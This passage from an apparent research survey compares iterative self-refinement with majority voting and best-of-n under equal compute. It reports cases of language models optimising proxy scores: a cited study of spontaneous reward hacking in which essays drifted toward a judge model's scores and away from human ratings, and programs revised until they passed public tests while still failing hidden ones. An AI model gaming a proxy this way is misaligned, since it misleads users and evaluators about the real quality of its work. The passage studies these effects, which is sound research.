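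Bilal and colleagues compared methods at equal compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Their method revises each solution until it stops changing, then spends the remaining budget on new samples. With the largest budget, it matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks, reaching 84.6% on MATH-500. Majority voting was better on the other two by up to 7.3 points. Replacing finished solutions with new samples added 3.0 to 6.0 points, while revising the initial solutions added at most 2.5.

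They also measured net repair, the share of revisions that correct a wrong answer minus the share that make a right answer wrong. Across combinations of model and benchmark, net repair correlated with their method's advantage over voting at 0.76. When net repair was negative, voting beat their method by 8.7 points on average. This supports the two-state account of when revision is worthwhile, although part of the correlation would arise under any account because repairs directly raise the method's accuracy.

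Net repair can also reflect formatting. In two settings with Gemma-4, only 37–41% of first answers were in the required box, compared with 98–100% of revised answers. Fixing the format accounted for most of the method's gain of 7.0 to 14.5 points in those settings.

### When a score guides the revisions

Refinement often uses a score to decide which revisions to keep, so it optimizes a proxy. In the simplest version, the model writes a new answer in each round and keeps it only if it scores higher than the current one. After t rounds, the current answer is the highest-scoring of t + 1 independent samples. Its gold reward must therefore match that of best-of-n with n = t + 1, including any fall after a peak. In the divisor example, accuracy would peak after two rounds.

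Real revisions build on the current answer, so they can reach answers that the model would hardly ever write from scratch. Best-of-6 makes any answer at most six times as probable, but five successive revisions have no such limit. If each one makes some type of answer ten times as probable, the five together make it 100,000 times as probable. The earlier bound on the loss from trusting the proxy therefore doesn't apply, and gold reward could fall sooner in refinement than in best-of-n. It could also fall later if revisions make only small changes or soon stop changing the answer.

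The risk is greater when the model scores its own work, because it may make the same mistake as writer and as judge. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in which a language model revised essays in response to scores from a model acting as judge, and the scores drifted away from human ratings. The drift depended on the model's size and on whether the writer and the judge shared the same context.

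A newer example comes from Gu and colleagues' programming experiments, where the proxy was a small set of public tests and the gold standard added hidden ones. The model revised its program until it passed the public tests, so refinement could stop at a program that still failed the hidden tests. This produces a plateau instead of a decline, as with the pass-or-fail verifiers discussed earlier.

The researchers then also gave the model the errors from the hidden tests. Refinement caught up with independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. The imperfect proxy had therefore partly limited refinement. However, the extra errors also told the model what to fix, so the experiment can't establish whether refinement improved because of a better stopping rule or better feedback.

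Refinement can also end too early when the model judges its own solution. Bilal and colleagues tested a version in which the model first judged its solution and corrected it only if it found a fault. In this version, 69% of revisions left the solution unchanged, compared with 23% under their usual method, and fewer corrected a wrong answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 1.5 points lower.

Accuracy can fall with more rounds even without reward hacking. In another comparison, the model kept revising with random sampling, and no score was used to choose which revisions to keep. As the budget grew, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 79.3% to 59.0%. The revisions ruined more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones, which is enough to explain the decline.

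The MarkovScale results include a possible case of accuracy falling with more rounds when a scorer is used. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 53.3%, 56.7%, 50.0% and 46.7% with limits of 8, 16, 32 and 64 rounds, respectively. But the drop from the peak is only three questions out of thirty, and QwQ-32B improved from 70.0% to 76.7% on the same benchmark.

An experimenter could test whether the score causes a decline in gold reward by running refinement with two rules for accepting revisions. One rule accepts a revision only if its score is higher, and the other accepts revisions at random, matching the first rule's acceptance rate in each round. If gold reward falls only under the first rule, the score is responsible, but if it falls equally under both, the revisions themselves are lowering it. Adding best-of-n with the same scorer and compute would show whether gold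 reward peaks earlier in refinement.
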